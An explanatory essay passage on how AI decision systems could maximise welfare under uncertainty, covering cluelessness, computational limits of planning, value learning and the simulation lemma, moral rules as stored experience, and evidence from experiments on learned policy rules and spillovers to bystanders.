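In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), Andreas Mogensen applied the liberal rule, which he calls the maximality rule, to charity. He argued that once donors admit how important and obscure the indirect effects are, the rule no longer requires them to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. He concluded that we lack a convincing theory of choice that accounts properly for our uncertainty and still supports the usual rankings of charities. He did not recommend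 Make-A-Wish. Chappell worries that this approach could put an imaginary For Malaria Foundation on a par with the Against Malaria Foundation, which he takes as a possible reason to doubt the assumptions behind the approach.

The alternative is to insist on one probability. Greaves allows that this may be correct, in which case a rational person settles on a number somehow and uses it to calculate expected value. A language model asked for *p* will supply a number. But if one model gives 0.3 and another gives 0.5, the first figure implies a loss of 300 units and the second a gain of 500, even though both models may have the same evidence. A single system used everywhere would also repeat its arbitrary choice in every district.

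Greaves herself is unsure how much this matters. A government deciding whether to go to war, or a student choosing a degree, also faces conflicting reasons and has no agreed way to weigh them. Most people accept that such decisions are somewhat arbitrary and make them anyway. She suggests that our unease about charity may be exaggerated or have another cause. The comparison is reassuring about having to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice, but it gives us no more information about the effects of what we choose.

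### Acting where one knows most

Jackson used the doctor example in answering a different objection, that consequentialism leaves too little room for friends and family. He argued that an agent who gives everyone equal weight should still often concentrate on a few people. He gave the example of a police inspector planning how to control a large football crowd. The inspector could let officers roam and help wherever they think best, or assign each squad a section. The second plan may well do more good for the whole crowd, even though each squad largely ignores most of it. Similarly, people usually know what their own children and friends want and can see whether their help is working, so their efforts are likely to do more good there.

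The argument makes partiality depend on knowledge, so partiality weakens as an agent learns more about strangers. Suppose a system can help either someone it knows well, who is certain to gain 0.5 SD, or a stranger, who has a 60% chance of gaining 1 SD and a 40% chance of losing 0.5 SD. The stranger's expected gain is 0.4 SD, so the system should help the person it knows. If it could tell in advance which strangers would benefit, it should help them instead, because each would gain 1 SD.

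The system has to predict how its actions would affect strangers, which takes more than information about them. Li and Ji's results show that a model can describe people realistically and still wrongly predict how they will respond. Until its forecasts of effects improve, Jackson's reasoning implies that a learned system would favour people who are well represented in its data, because their gains are more certain. It would tend to pass over the subsistence farmer, even though his welfare counts equally in the sum.

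Knowing more about living strangers also does little to help predict what their descendants will do. An agent with excellent data on a whole country would have less reason to favour some of its present inhabitants over others, but it might be as clueless as anyone else about the year 2300.

### Rules of thumb for clueless agents

In "Heuristics for clueless agents" (2020), David Thorstad and Mogensen took up the practical problem of how agents can make decisions without getting stuck or spending far too much effort on each one because it might affect the distant future. Their solution is to ask whether an agent has a rational procedure for deciding, separately from whether it picks the best option. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, can be a rational procedure even if it simplifies or ignores the long-term effects that matter most.

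Ignoring information can improve decisions when the information is poor. If a system's long-run forecasts are almost entirely noise, properly shrinking them toward zero would leave almost nothing, so the system can ignore the long run and get nearly the same ranking of options with far less work.

Ignoring remote effects gives a bad ranking if the real long-run differences are large and partly predictable. A rule that ignored everything after ten years would give no reason to reject a programme that slowly poisons the groundwater. Lenman also worries, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, that consequentialism cannot be used even to choose a method of deciding, because the effects of using a method are as hard to foresee as the effects of an act. The reply from expected value works here too, but only to the extent that the remote effects of following the rule are balanced. Moral rules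 that people have tested over generations may have better support than a rule an agent has just invented, but only with respect to effects that appeared in time for someone to notice.

### What better forecasting could resolve

Better prediction would help a great deal with some of these uncertainties and hardly at all with others.

| Uncertainty | Would more data or a better predictor reduce it? |
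|---|---|
| How a programme affects its living bystanders | Yes, mainly through experiments that measure spillovers |
| How falling child mortality changes birth rates | Partly, from records of many countries over decades |
| Whether a larger population will make life better or worse in 2150 | Only a little, since past growth took place under different conditions |
| Which particular people will exist in 2150 | No, because this depends on timing down to the second |
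| Whether an extra happy life makes the world better | No, because this is a moral question |

Nobody could record enough detail to predict who will be born in 2150, but a system doesn't usually need to. If each story in which an action does good is paired with an equally plausible one in which it does as much harm, the expected effect is zero, so even enormous uncertainty about these effects doesn't make forecasting harder. Knowing exactly who will be born would matter only if the system could use that knowledge to choose between actions.

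The effects of population and politics are a harder problem for a forecaster because data can reduce the uncertainty without removing it. A better predictor might find stronger evidence about how birth rates respond to lower child mortality, or whether foreign aid has weakened public health services. It would still have to judge how far those patterns will hold under different technology and institutions, and it may not be able to check that judgement for a century.

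Research can be useful without settling such a question completely. In the job programme, *p* ranged from 0.2 to 0.7, and the break-even point was 0.375. If a study of earlier programmes could rule out values below 0.45, the expected total would be at least +300 units for every remaining value, and all three of Greaves's rules would favour the programme over doing nothing. A study that ruled out only values above 0.5 would narrow the range by almost as much but would not change the decision.

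## Learned rules and value estimates in place of calculation

Even a system that could forecast every effect perfectly might not have time to find the best plan. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, separates forecasting from the search for the best plan by imagining a machine with an oracle, a device that instantly reports how good the results of any plan would be. The machine then only has to compare plans.

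To choose a single action, the machine queries the oracle about each option, so 1,000 possible actions take 1,000 queries. It needs far more if actions interact. A job programme and a bus to the factory may each achieve little without the other, so the machine has to query the oracle about them together. With *n* available actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, not counting doing nothing. If order also matters, the number is much larger.

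| Available actions | Combinations | Combinations in every possible order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

Stenseke gives the example of a salad bar with 30 ingredients, where evaluating every combination at one per second would take about 34 years. A machine that evaluated a billion per second would need about one second for 30 ingredients, 13 days for 50 and 37 years for 60. Each extra ingredient doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

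Planning is harder still when the machine cannot see the whole situation. Suppose a ministry chooses among 10 options each month and then receives one of two reports, "unemployment up" or "unemployment down". It must plan for both reports after every option, which makes 20 branches a month and about 10 trillion paths over 10 months, compared with 10 billion without the reports. Computer scientists have proved that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps under partial observation is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The best known methods can take exponentially long. If the future has no fixed end, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case, however long it runs.

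Without the oracle, the machine also has to work out what causes what. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Stenseke cites proofs that calculating probabilities in such networks, even approximately, is intractable in general.

### What worst-case results show

These proofs concern the hardest problems of each kind, and many real problems are easier. If the 30 actions fall into ten groups of three, and only actions in the same group interact, the machine can choose the best combination in each group separately. Each group has eight possible combinations, including none of the three, so the machine needs 80 questions instead of a billion. Stenseke also notes that calculation is fast in a Bayesian network shaped like a chain, where each event depends only on the one before. But a simplification that makes the problem easy may also make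 the answer wrong. If programmes in two of the groups compete for the same workers, for example, the machine will miss this because it considers each group separately.

Many of the results also concern finding the best plan. A system that accepted a plan worth 99% of the best might finish much sooner. Stenseke replies that a fast method may guarantee much less than 99%, and that someone has to decide how large a loss is acceptable. That is a fair objection, but longer calculation also delays the benefits. If another month of planning would improve a programme by 1% but the delay would reduce its participants' gain by 5%, a welfare maximiser should stop planning.

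Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This follows if a perfect machine must find the best plan in every possible case, but it leaves open how often ordinary decisions are that hard and how much welfare a system loses by settling for a good plan. Stenseke finds similar difficulties for machines that follow duties instead of maximising welfare, because checking what a set of rules implies in formal logic can also take exponentially long. Rules therefore save computation only if they are simple to apply.

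### How a value estimate replaces a search

A system that chooses among 10 options at each of 10 steps would have to compare 10¹⁰ sequences in a full search. It can instead use a value estimate, a learned prediction of how good the future will be after a given action. At each step, it scores the 10 options without searching later steps and takes the highest-scoring one, which requires 100 evaluations in all.

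The usual basis for such estimates is the Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman. One form of it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σₛ′ ( P(s′ | s, a) × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) )

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is an action, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action in that situation. r(s, a) is the welfare the action adds immediately, and γ is the discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*, and Σ sums over all the situations it might lead to. The value of an action is its immediate gain plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. The system only has to look one step ahead, because the value of the next situation already includes everything that follows.

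At first the system does not know the values, so it starts with guesses and corrects them. In Q-learning, a common method, it makes this correction after every action:

new estimate = old estimate + α × ( r + γ × best next estimate − old estimate )

The learning rate α controls the size of the correction. Suppose the system values a training scheme at 300 units. It runs the scheme, records a gain of 50 units in the first year, and ends up in a situation where it values the best action at 400. With γ at 0.9, the scheme now appears to be worth 50 + 360 = 410 units, or 110 more than the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the system raises the estimate by 11 units to 311. The estimates approach the true values if the world stays the same, the system tries every action often enough in every situation, and it gradually lowers α.

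Learned rules and value estimates move most of the computation from the moment of decision to training. This saves computation when a system makes many similar decisions, because it trains once and uses the result each time. A system can also combine search with learning, for example by searching three steps ahead, which covers 1,000 sequences, and using value estimates for everything after that. Programs that play the board game Go combine the two in this way. Stenseke points out that games suit such learning because a board is easy to represent and the reward is clear. A program can also lose thousands of practice games without harming anyone, but a ministry cannot safely learn by trying every policy.

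### The forecast inside the estimate

A system that learns still has to forecast. In the example, the system observed only 50 of the 410 units and took the other 360 from its existing estimate of what later years would bring. That estimate also depends on the probabilities in the Bellman equation, even if the system never calculates them, because outcomes that happened often during training influenced it more.

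This becomes a problem when the probabilities change. Suppose that a course leads to steady work 80% of the time, which is worth 1 unit to the person trained. The other 20% of the time it wastes a year and costs 0.5 units. The value of the course is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7

In a recession the two probabilities are reversed, and the course is worth

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2

A system that stored only the number 0.7 will keep recommending the course until enough people have taken it and failed to find work. If it had stored the probabilities and the outcomes separately, it could have updated the probabilities as soon as it learned of the recession. Researchers call the first kind of learning model-free and the second model-based. Model-free learning makes decisions with less computation, but the stored number does not include the reasons for it, so the system cannot identify which of its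 estimates a change in the world has made obsolete.

The discount factor, γ, also affects how much the welfare of future people counts. With γ at 0.9 a year, a gain in 50 years counts for about 0.5% as much as the same gain today, and with γ at 0.99 it counts for about 61% as much. Designers set γ below 1 partly because a sum over an endless future might otherwise be infinite, so a choice made for mathematical convenience could lead the system to neglect people who live later.

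### How errors in a learned model grow

Model-based learning has its own weakness, which is that small errors in the model can accumulate over a long forecast. A result known as the simulation lemma limits how large the total error can be. Suppose that the welfare gained at each step lies between 0 and *R*, and that the model's probabilities for the next situation are off by at most δ. For example, δ is 0.01 if the model gives a 70% chance of finding work when the true chance is 69%. If the system judges the immediate gains correctly, then for any fixed way of acting,

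error in the estimated value ≤ γ × δ × *R* ÷ (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1 ÷ (1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the total. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses that the possible error grows with the square of this horizon. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows that this is because the model can make a mistake at every step, and each mistake can affect the value of everything after it.

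The table takes *R* as 1 unit and δ as 0.01.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon (steps) | 10 | 100 |
| Effective horizon squared | 100 | 10,000 |
| Highest possible value (units) | 10 | 100 |
| Limit on the error (units) | 0.9 | 99 |

With the shorter horizon, an error of one percentage point per step can shift the estimate by at most 9% of the highest possible value. The limit rises to 99% with the longer horizon, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing about the accuracy of that estimate.

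*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves that the true limit is lower and grows less than proportionally with the error in the model. For example, if the model and reality have at most a 1% chance of diverging at each step, they have at least about a 37% chance of still agreeing after 100 steps. Even if the model is wrong by a full unit at every step after they diverge, the total error is at most about 0.83 units with the shorter horizon and 50 out of 100 with the longer one, though an error of 50 could still reverse most decisions.

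All these figures are upper limits. Mistakes in different directions partly cancel, and an error that affects two actions equally does not change which is better. Misjudging the welfare gained at each step also matters less than misjudging what happens next. If the system overstates it by 0.01 units at every step, the total is too high by 0.1 units with the shorter horizon and 1 unit with the longer one.

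The effects of new policies are harder to forecast. A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the model's average error on the data it learned from, and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. A labour-market model that learned from years of small job programmes might be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a programme that employs half a town. The system would have few records of anything similar, and most of the effects would fall on people who never took part in the earlier programmes.

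The lemma does not apply to a value estimate trained directly on real outcomes, which uses no model. But an AI system receives no data on outcomes for unseen people, so it cannot train the estimate on what happens to them.

### Moral rules as stored experience

People also store the results of past decisions, often as moral rules. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, built a small simulation of how this saves effort. An agent repeatedly faced ten situations, each with several possible actions of different value. One version of the agent tried every action, then compared all the recorded results each time a situation came up again. Another compared the results once, stored the best action as a rule, and followed that rule from then on. Both reached the best possible results, but the rule follower used a twentieth of the computation.

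The simulation was very favourable to rules. The same ten situations kept returning, their values never changed, and the agent saw the full result of each action immediately. It had to try the harmful actions to learn that they were harmful. If the values had changed after the agent stored its rules, it would have kept following those rules because nothing in the design made it check them.

Mill similarly thought that people could rely on long experience instead of calculating each time. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he addressed the objection that people have no time before acting to calculate the effects on general happiness. He replied that there had been ample time, namely "the whole past duration of the human species". He compared inherited moral rules to the nautical almanac, which astronomers calculate before sailors go to sea. He expected people to keep improving the rules, and to go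 back to the principle of utility when two rules conflict. Stenseke notes that Mill, like Bentham, offered the principle as a standard for judging actions rather than as a procedure for choosing them.

Mill's reply works best for effects that people could see. Anyone in a village could learn what theft does to trust between neighbours. Helping an unemployed graduate find work looks kind under almost any traditional rule, but an experiment in 235 French labour markets found signs that such help can make other people less likely to find work. A counsellor could not have learned this from ordinary experience, because the counsellor never met the people who lost out.

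Mill also thought that most people rarely affect more than a few others and usually need to consider only those few. He made an exception for people with the power to do good on a large scale, who should consider the public. A system that affects a million people is in their position, so this part of his reply does not apply to it.

### Hare's two levels

The British philosopher R. M. Hare developed the idea further in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple learned principles, such as keeping promises, and feel reluctant to break them. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone, and use the answer to choose principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited powers of thought, complete knowledge and no selfish bias, who could do all its moral thinking at the critical level. He also imagined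 a "prole", who is so limited in thought and knowledge, and so selfish, that he has to rely on intuition, and he placed real people somewhere between the two.

An AI system that can compare a billion plans a second resembles Hare's archangel in speed, but it lacks the archangel's knowledge if it has no data on the people its plans affect. Its ignorance makes it like the prole in this respect, and Hare's argument gives it the same reason to be cautious about breaking good rules.

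Hare worried that people who think critically under pressure will persuade themselves that their own case is an exception. An unselfish system can make much the same mistake through the optimiser's curse, because it will tend to break a rule when its forecast is too favourable. Suppose that breaking a certain rule reduces total welfare by 200 units on average, with a standard deviation of 100 in the true effects, and that the system's forecasts have a typical error of 200 units. If the system breaks the rule whenever its forecast is positive, it will do so in about 19% of cases. In those cases, the average forecast will be a gain of about 122 units, but the average result will be a loss of about 136.

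A good rule therefore contains information that a forecast for one case lacks, and the system should combine the two. With these figures, shrinkage gives the forecast a weight of 0.2, so a forecast gain of 300 units becomes

−200 + 0.2 × ( 300 + 200 ) = −100

The system should break the rule only if its forecast exceeds 800 units. If its typical forecasting error were 50 units instead of 200, the threshold would be 50 units. Breaking the rule is therefore justified more often for a system that forecasts more accurately.

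This reasoning holds only if the average of −200 comes from cases like the current one. In a situation the rule was never tested on, the average might be quite different, and the system would be combining a poor forecast with an irrelevant record.

### How people learn when to rely on rules

People seem to change how much they rely on rules according to the results they see. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with 2,328 participants. Participants faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records in order to convict tax evaders. In each dilemma, one option followed a moral rule and the other looked better on a weighing of costs and benefits. After each choice, participants read about its outcome. For a randomly chosen half of them, following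 the rule always turned out well and cost–benefit reasoning always turned out badly. For the other half, it was the reverse.

In the first experiment, when the cost–benefit option was successful, the share of participants choosing it rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last. When following rules was successful, that share fell from 56% to 44%. Across the experiments where the researchers modelled how people learned, at most about 5% of participants showed no sign of learning from outcomes. This suggests that many people who insist on rules do so partly because rules have worked for them.

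Participants also applied what they had learned to new decisions. In the second experiment, they divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. People who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £98 on average, while the others gave it £87. In the third experiment, the difference in donations was not statistically significant across all participants, but it appeared among those who seemed to have learned about the general strategy. The fourth experiment included only such people, and their donations still differed about two hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study.

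Maier and colleagues see this as evidence that moral learning can be fast and adaptive, but it also shows how stored experience can mislead. The charities were the same for everyone, and the researchers randomly assigned the lesson each person would learn. A participant's experience with fictional tax evaders contained no information about vaccine trials, but it still influenced the donation.

People seemed to learn to trust cost–benefit reasoning more easily than rules. In the second experiment, about 89% of those who saw cost–benefit reasoning succeed seemed to learn about the strategy itself, compared with 28% of those who saw rules succeed. Most of the others in the second group seemed to learn something about acting versus not acting. Maier and colleagues suggest this is because cost–benefit reasoning is one strategy that applies everywhere, while the relevant rule changed from dilemma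 to dilemma. A system that learns from outcomes might also struggle to learn that rules are reliable in general, because it would get little evidence for each one.

The experiments gave people prompt, unambiguous results that always favoured the same strategy. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that when consequences are delayed, unclear or invisible, people may learn more from social influences such as praise and blame.

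People can also give a strategy credit for results it did not cause. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, had 130 people make 125 choices about a runaway wagon. One track led towards a colleague and the other towards a city's water supply. In 30% of cases, a computer error sent the wagon down the track the person had not chosen. Someone who reasons about causes would not become more confident in their choice because an error produced a good result.

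When the order had gone through, people repeated their choice 90% of the time after a good result and 87% after a bad one. After an error, they repeated it 89% of the time whatever the result. The statistical analysis found signs that people used both kinds of learning, partly taking account of the error and partly just repeating what had gone well. The effects were small, since most people repeated their choice most of the time. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues found in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* that people rely more on model-free learning when learning to avoid harming others than when protecting themselves.

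People learn moral rules from feedback, even when the feedback has nothing to do with welfare. Participants in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* learned arbitrary moral rules within 30 trials. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* applies the same idea to how much each person's welfare counts. Its simulated agents give a person's welfare more weight if considering that person led to better results than expected, and less if the results were worse. A system that learned this way might stop counting people who could never reward it. Since total welfare counts everyone equally, designers would have to fix the weights in advance and let the system learn only how to forecast.

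### Shortcuts for AI systems

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should choose between rules and careful reasoning according to what each would cost. Their ideal is contractualist, which means that a system should do what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Since a system can rarely gather everyone to negotiate, it would use cheaper substitutes, such as simulating the negotiation or applying a rule that earlier negotiations support. In outline, it should

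choose the method *m* that maximises E( benefit of the decision that *m* produces − cost of using *m* )

Levine and colleagues measure the benefit by multiplying people's gains instead of adding them. For example, one option might give two people 1 and 9 units, and another might give them 4 each. A welfare maximiser would choose the first because its sum is higher (10 versus 8), but their system would choose the second because its product is higher (16 versus 9). Their method of weighing benefit against cost would also work with a sum, and they hope researchers with other moral ideals will adapt it.

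Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases, and a careful forecast would correct every mistake but uses resources worth 10 units of welfare each time. If a mistake reduces welfare by 500 units, the forecast prevents an average loss of 25 units and is worth making. If a mistake reduces welfare by 100 units, the forecast prevents an average loss of only 5, and the system should follow the rule.

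Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 short stories about AI agents. In one, an AI research assistant could save a $1 million grant application by reading a file without permission. The file's owner would also benefit but could not be reached. In an easier version, the assistant wanted a date for a footnote, and the file contained protected genetic data. Models told to follow rules gave short, accurate answers in the easy cases but had low accuracy in the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfectly accurate in both but gave the longest answers. When the models could choose between the two methods, they mostly used rules in the easy cases and simulated negotiation more often in the hard ones. This gave high accuracy with less computation than simulating negotiation every time.

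This shows that a model can adjust its effort to the case, but it is weak evidence that the model would choose well in practice. The researchers set the correct answers themselves, and breaking the rule was correct in every hard case. They defined the correct answer as the one that benefits everybody, which is what the negotiating models were told to look for. The stories described the likely gains and harms, so the models had little to forecast. None of the hard cases tested whether a model would keep to a rule when breaking it only seemed beneficial.

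Levine and colleagues argue that linking rules to the reasoning behind them helps a system to adapt. A town may forbid noise after 10 pm because neighbours want to sleep. If all the neighbours are at the same New Year's party and have agreed to the noise, a system that links the rule to its purpose can recognise an exception. A stored value estimate lacks this advantage because it does not include its reasons. But the system needs accurate information about whether everyone affected has agreed. The exception would be a mistake if someone two streets away, whom nobody had asked, was trying to sleep.

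The system also has to detect that a case is unusual before it can switch to more careful reasoning. In the experiment, the models had instructions to simulate a negotiation only if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise to apply a rule. A job programme that harms each of a million bystanders by 0.001 SD would probably not trigger the simulation, because job programmes are common and no single person loses enough to notice. Yet the bystanders' total loss would outweigh the participants' gain.

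Designers could instead require a careful forecast whenever an action affects many people, even if the effect on each is small. That rule would cover the job programme, but it would also cover nearly everything a national government does. The system would then save little computation in the decisions that matter most, and it would again depend on forecasts of spillovers and late effects, which are the hardest to make.

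## The feedback that learning needs from the people affected

A system may not have to trace an action's effects if it can try several policies and measure how people fare under each. A trial can show that a drug saves lives even if nobody knows how it works or which patients it will save. Similarly, a system might learn which policy produces the most welfare without forecasting what happens to any one person. This is the best reason to expect learning to reduce how much a system must forecast, but it requires the system to observe outcomes for the people whose welfare it is adding up.

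### Choosing a rule by its measured results

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be Treated?*, study a method they call empirical welfare maximisation. The method uses an experiment to estimate the total welfare that each allowed rule for choosing participants would produce, then picks the rule with the highest estimate.

One experiment can test many rules. Suppose researchers offer a training course to a random half of 2,000 job seekers, and a ministry is considering the rule "train everyone under 30 and nobody else". About half of the 2,000 people have already received what this rule would have given them, namely the younger people who got the course and the older people who didn't. Chance put them in that position, so their average welfare is a fair estimate of average welfare under the rule. The researchers can then sort the same 2,000 people again to estimate the results of a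 different rule. In general,

estimated welfare of a rule = average of ( match × outcome ÷ probability )

where "match" is 1 if a person received what the rule would have given them and 0 if not, and "probability" is the chance they had of receiving it.

If half of the job seekers are under 30, and the course raises their welfare by 0.4 SD but lowers older job seekers' welfare by 0.1 SD, the rules compare as follows.

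| Rule | Average gain (SD) | Gain per 1,000 job seekers (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Train nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Train everyone | 0.15 | 150 |
| Train only people under 30 | 0.20 | 200 |
| Train only people aged 30 or over | −0.05 | −50 |

The system only has to find the highest of these four averages. Some people under 30 may lose from the course and some older people would have gained, but the system doesn't need to identify them.

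The usual alternative is to forecast each person's gain with a regression and treat everyone whose forecast gain is positive. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that if the regression has the wrong form, this method may never find the best available rule, however much data the system has. For example, a regression might model the gain as falling steadily with age when it actually drops suddenly at 30. Empirical welfare maximisation avoids this problem because it compares the rules by their results.

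The method also lets a ministry exclude rules that are illegal or too complicated to administer, subtract the cost of the course from each participant's outcome, or cap the number of places. But adding the same number to everyone's outcome can change which rule comes out best, because the number of people who match each rule varies by chance. This is a problem for welfare, which has no natural zero. Kitagawa and Tetenov correct for it by first subtracting the average outcome from each person's outcome.

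### How much welfare a learned rule can lose

The chosen rule may not be the best one, because its estimate may be too high by chance. If every estimate is within 0.03 SD of the truth, the best rule's estimate is at most 0.03 too low and the chosen rule's estimate is at most 0.03 too high. The chosen rule is therefore at most 0.06 SD worse than the best. Kitagawa and Tetenov use this reasoning to prove that

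average welfare lost ≤ C × ( M ÷ κ ) × √( v ÷ n )

Here *n* is the number of people in the experiment, *M* is the range of possible outcomes, and C is a fixed number. κ is a lower limit on each person's chance of getting the treatment and on their chance of going without it.

The complexity of the allowed rules, *v*, is their VC dimension, which is the largest number of people whom the rules could divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. If a rule can only set a maximum age, *v* is 1, because no such rule could treat a 40-year-old and leave out a 20-year-old. If a rule can add up points for ten traits and treat everyone above some score, *v* is 11. The points rules need 11 times as many people as the age rules for the same guarantee, because they can fit chance patterns in the data more closely.

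Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that no other method has a guarantee that improves faster with more data. For any method, there is some population in which it loses at least about 0.03 × *M* × √(*v* ÷ *n*) on average, provided that *n* is at least 16 times *v*. With outcomes that range over 6 SD, ten traits and 11,000 people, this minimum loss is about 0.006 SD per person. Many real populations are easier than this worst case. The loss shrinks faster as the experiment grows if the allowed rules include the best possible one and few people have gains close to zero.

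These results measure the loss against the best allowed rule, so a ministry that allows only crude rules may miss larger gains. But *Model Selection for Treatment Choice (2016)* notes that no such guarantee is possible if traits vary continuously and the ministry allows infinitely complex rules. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews a related result by the economist Jörg Stoye. If the system assumes nothing about how similar one person's response is to another's, the safest policy in the worst case is to ignore the experiment and toss a coin for each person. Under that extreme assumption, the system can't use results for someone aged exactly 35 to learn anything about someone a day older.

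The limit does not depend on how many people the rule will later cover. A random sample of 11,000 people can guide a policy for 50 million without a forecast for any of them. Learning reduces how much a system must forecast when it can sample the people whose welfare counts, measure how they fare, and assume that one person's treatment does not affect another.

The system must still do some forecasting for people who differ from those in the experiment. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that both groups respond alike, although the system can reweight the data if only the mix of traits differs. Opocher describes a more hopeful result for cases where responses differ. If the mix of traits is the same and the average effect may have shifted by up to some known amount, a cautious planner should lower every rule's expected welfare by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. That justifies keeping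 the rule that did best in the experiment, but it doesn't show that the rule will work well in the new place. The ranking can change under other assumptions about how responses differ.

### Cash in Kenya and an investment game

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) tried a related approach on data from the Kenyan cash programme. It used machine learning to predict how poor each household would be without a transfer and how much it would gain from one. Charities usually give to the poorest, but the study found that choosing households by poverty alone was generally not the best policy for social welfare, even if the planner cared strongly about redistribution.

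Suppose an extra dollar of spending does twice as much good for the poorer of two households. The transfer should still go to the other household if it would raise spending there by more than twice as much, perhaps because the family would invest the money in a shop. A system with data only on who is poor could not identify such cases.

Haushofer and colleagues analysed a past experiment, so they did not test the rule by giving out new money. Ranking households by their own gains also leaves out the gains to their neighbours, who seem to have received most of the total gain in spending.

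Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested a learned rule on new people in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Groups of four played an investment game in which they started with unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among them. An AI system learned a rule based partly on the fraction of their starting money that each player contributed. New players tried this rule and a rival, then voted for the one they preferred. The learned rule won majorities against several standard alternatives, such as equal shares.

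The system still needed forecasts of how people would respond, and it got them by practising on simulated players trained on recorded games to imitate real players' choices and votes. Everyone the rule affected could also play, see the result within minutes and vote. Votes show which rule people prefer, which may differ from the one that makes them better off. If each game had also slightly lowered the wages of a thousand people outside it, the votes would not have shown this.

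### The number of people an experiment would need

In the example of the job programme, an average loss of 0.0005 SD among a million bystanders cancels the gain to the 1,000 participants. To learn about such a loss from experience, a system would have to compare people exposed to the programme's side effects with people shielded from them. A standard formula gives the size of each group:

people per group = 2 × ( 1.96 + 0.84 )² ÷ effect²

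The effect is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Average effect (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.001 | 15.7 million |
| 0.0005 | 63 million |

Detecting the break-even loss would take 126 million people in all, but the programme has only a million bystanders. Even if researchers had an earlier measurement that correlated at 0.9 with the later one, they would need about 12 million people per group.

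The true requirement is probably higher, because researchers would have to randomise whole towns. If each town has 1,000 people and 1% of the variation in welfare is between towns, the requirement rises from 63 million to about 690 million.

This test is stricter than a welfare maximiser needs, however. Opocher reports Aleksey Tetenov's calculation that a one-sided test at the 5% level suits someone who gives about 102 times as much weight to the harm from adopting a bad policy as to the benefit lost by rejecting a good one. A system that weighs gains and losses equally should run the programme if its estimated net effect is positive.

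Even then, the answer would often be wrong when the decision is close. In an experiment on the million bystanders, with half of them shielded, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.002 SD. If the programme in fact has no effect on bystanders and is worth 500 units, the estimate would lead to the right decision only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require 5.7 million people in each group.

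Large mistakes would be much rarer. The average loss from following the estimate is greatest when the programme's true net effect is about 1,500 units above or below zero. The system then chooses wrongly about 23% of the time, so its average loss is about 340 units. An experiment can therefore be well worth running even if it has almost no chance of detecting an effect of 0.0005 SD.

A system could also pool results from many programmes of the same kind. With 100 such experiments, the standard error of the average effect on bystanders would fall to 0.0002 SD, small enough to usually distinguish no effect from the break-even loss. But researchers would have to measure the welfare of 100 million people, and the result would describe only the average programme.

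### When only users respond

A system that collects results only from the people it serves can learn to harm everyone else. Suppose it compares two versions of the job programme. The first raises participants' total welfare by 500 units and leaves bystanders unaffected. The second helps participants take jobs from bystanders. It raises participants' total welfare by 550 units, but bystanders lose 0.0003 SD each, or 300 units in total. The first version is worth 500 units overall and the second is worth 250, but the system will choose the second because its participants gain more. Data from more participants would only make the system more confident in this choice.

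The basic form of empirical welfare maximisation has the same weakness, because it assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. It would have favoured the French job counselling if it had only compared job seekers within the same towns. Card and Smith find a similar gap in common measures of fairness for AI systems, which count only the immediate results for the people a system makes decisions about. A lender could meet such a standard even if its loans contributed to a housing bubble.

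Complaints are an easy way to get feedback from outsiders, and they may work well when a factory's noise keeps its neighbours awake. They work badly for losses that people cannot notice or trace to their cause. A tenant whose rent has gone up because of a job programme may complain to her landlord, but she is unlikely to blame a programme she has never heard of. Unless someone measures effects like this, an AI system still has to forecast them without feedback.

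Even among applicants to a programme, a system may see results only for those it accepts. A lender could learn about the rest by approving some of them at random, but Card and Smith warn that a loan may badly harm people who can't afford it. They contrast this with medicine, where people broadly agree on the aims, results are likely to hold for other patients, and established safeguards protect participants.

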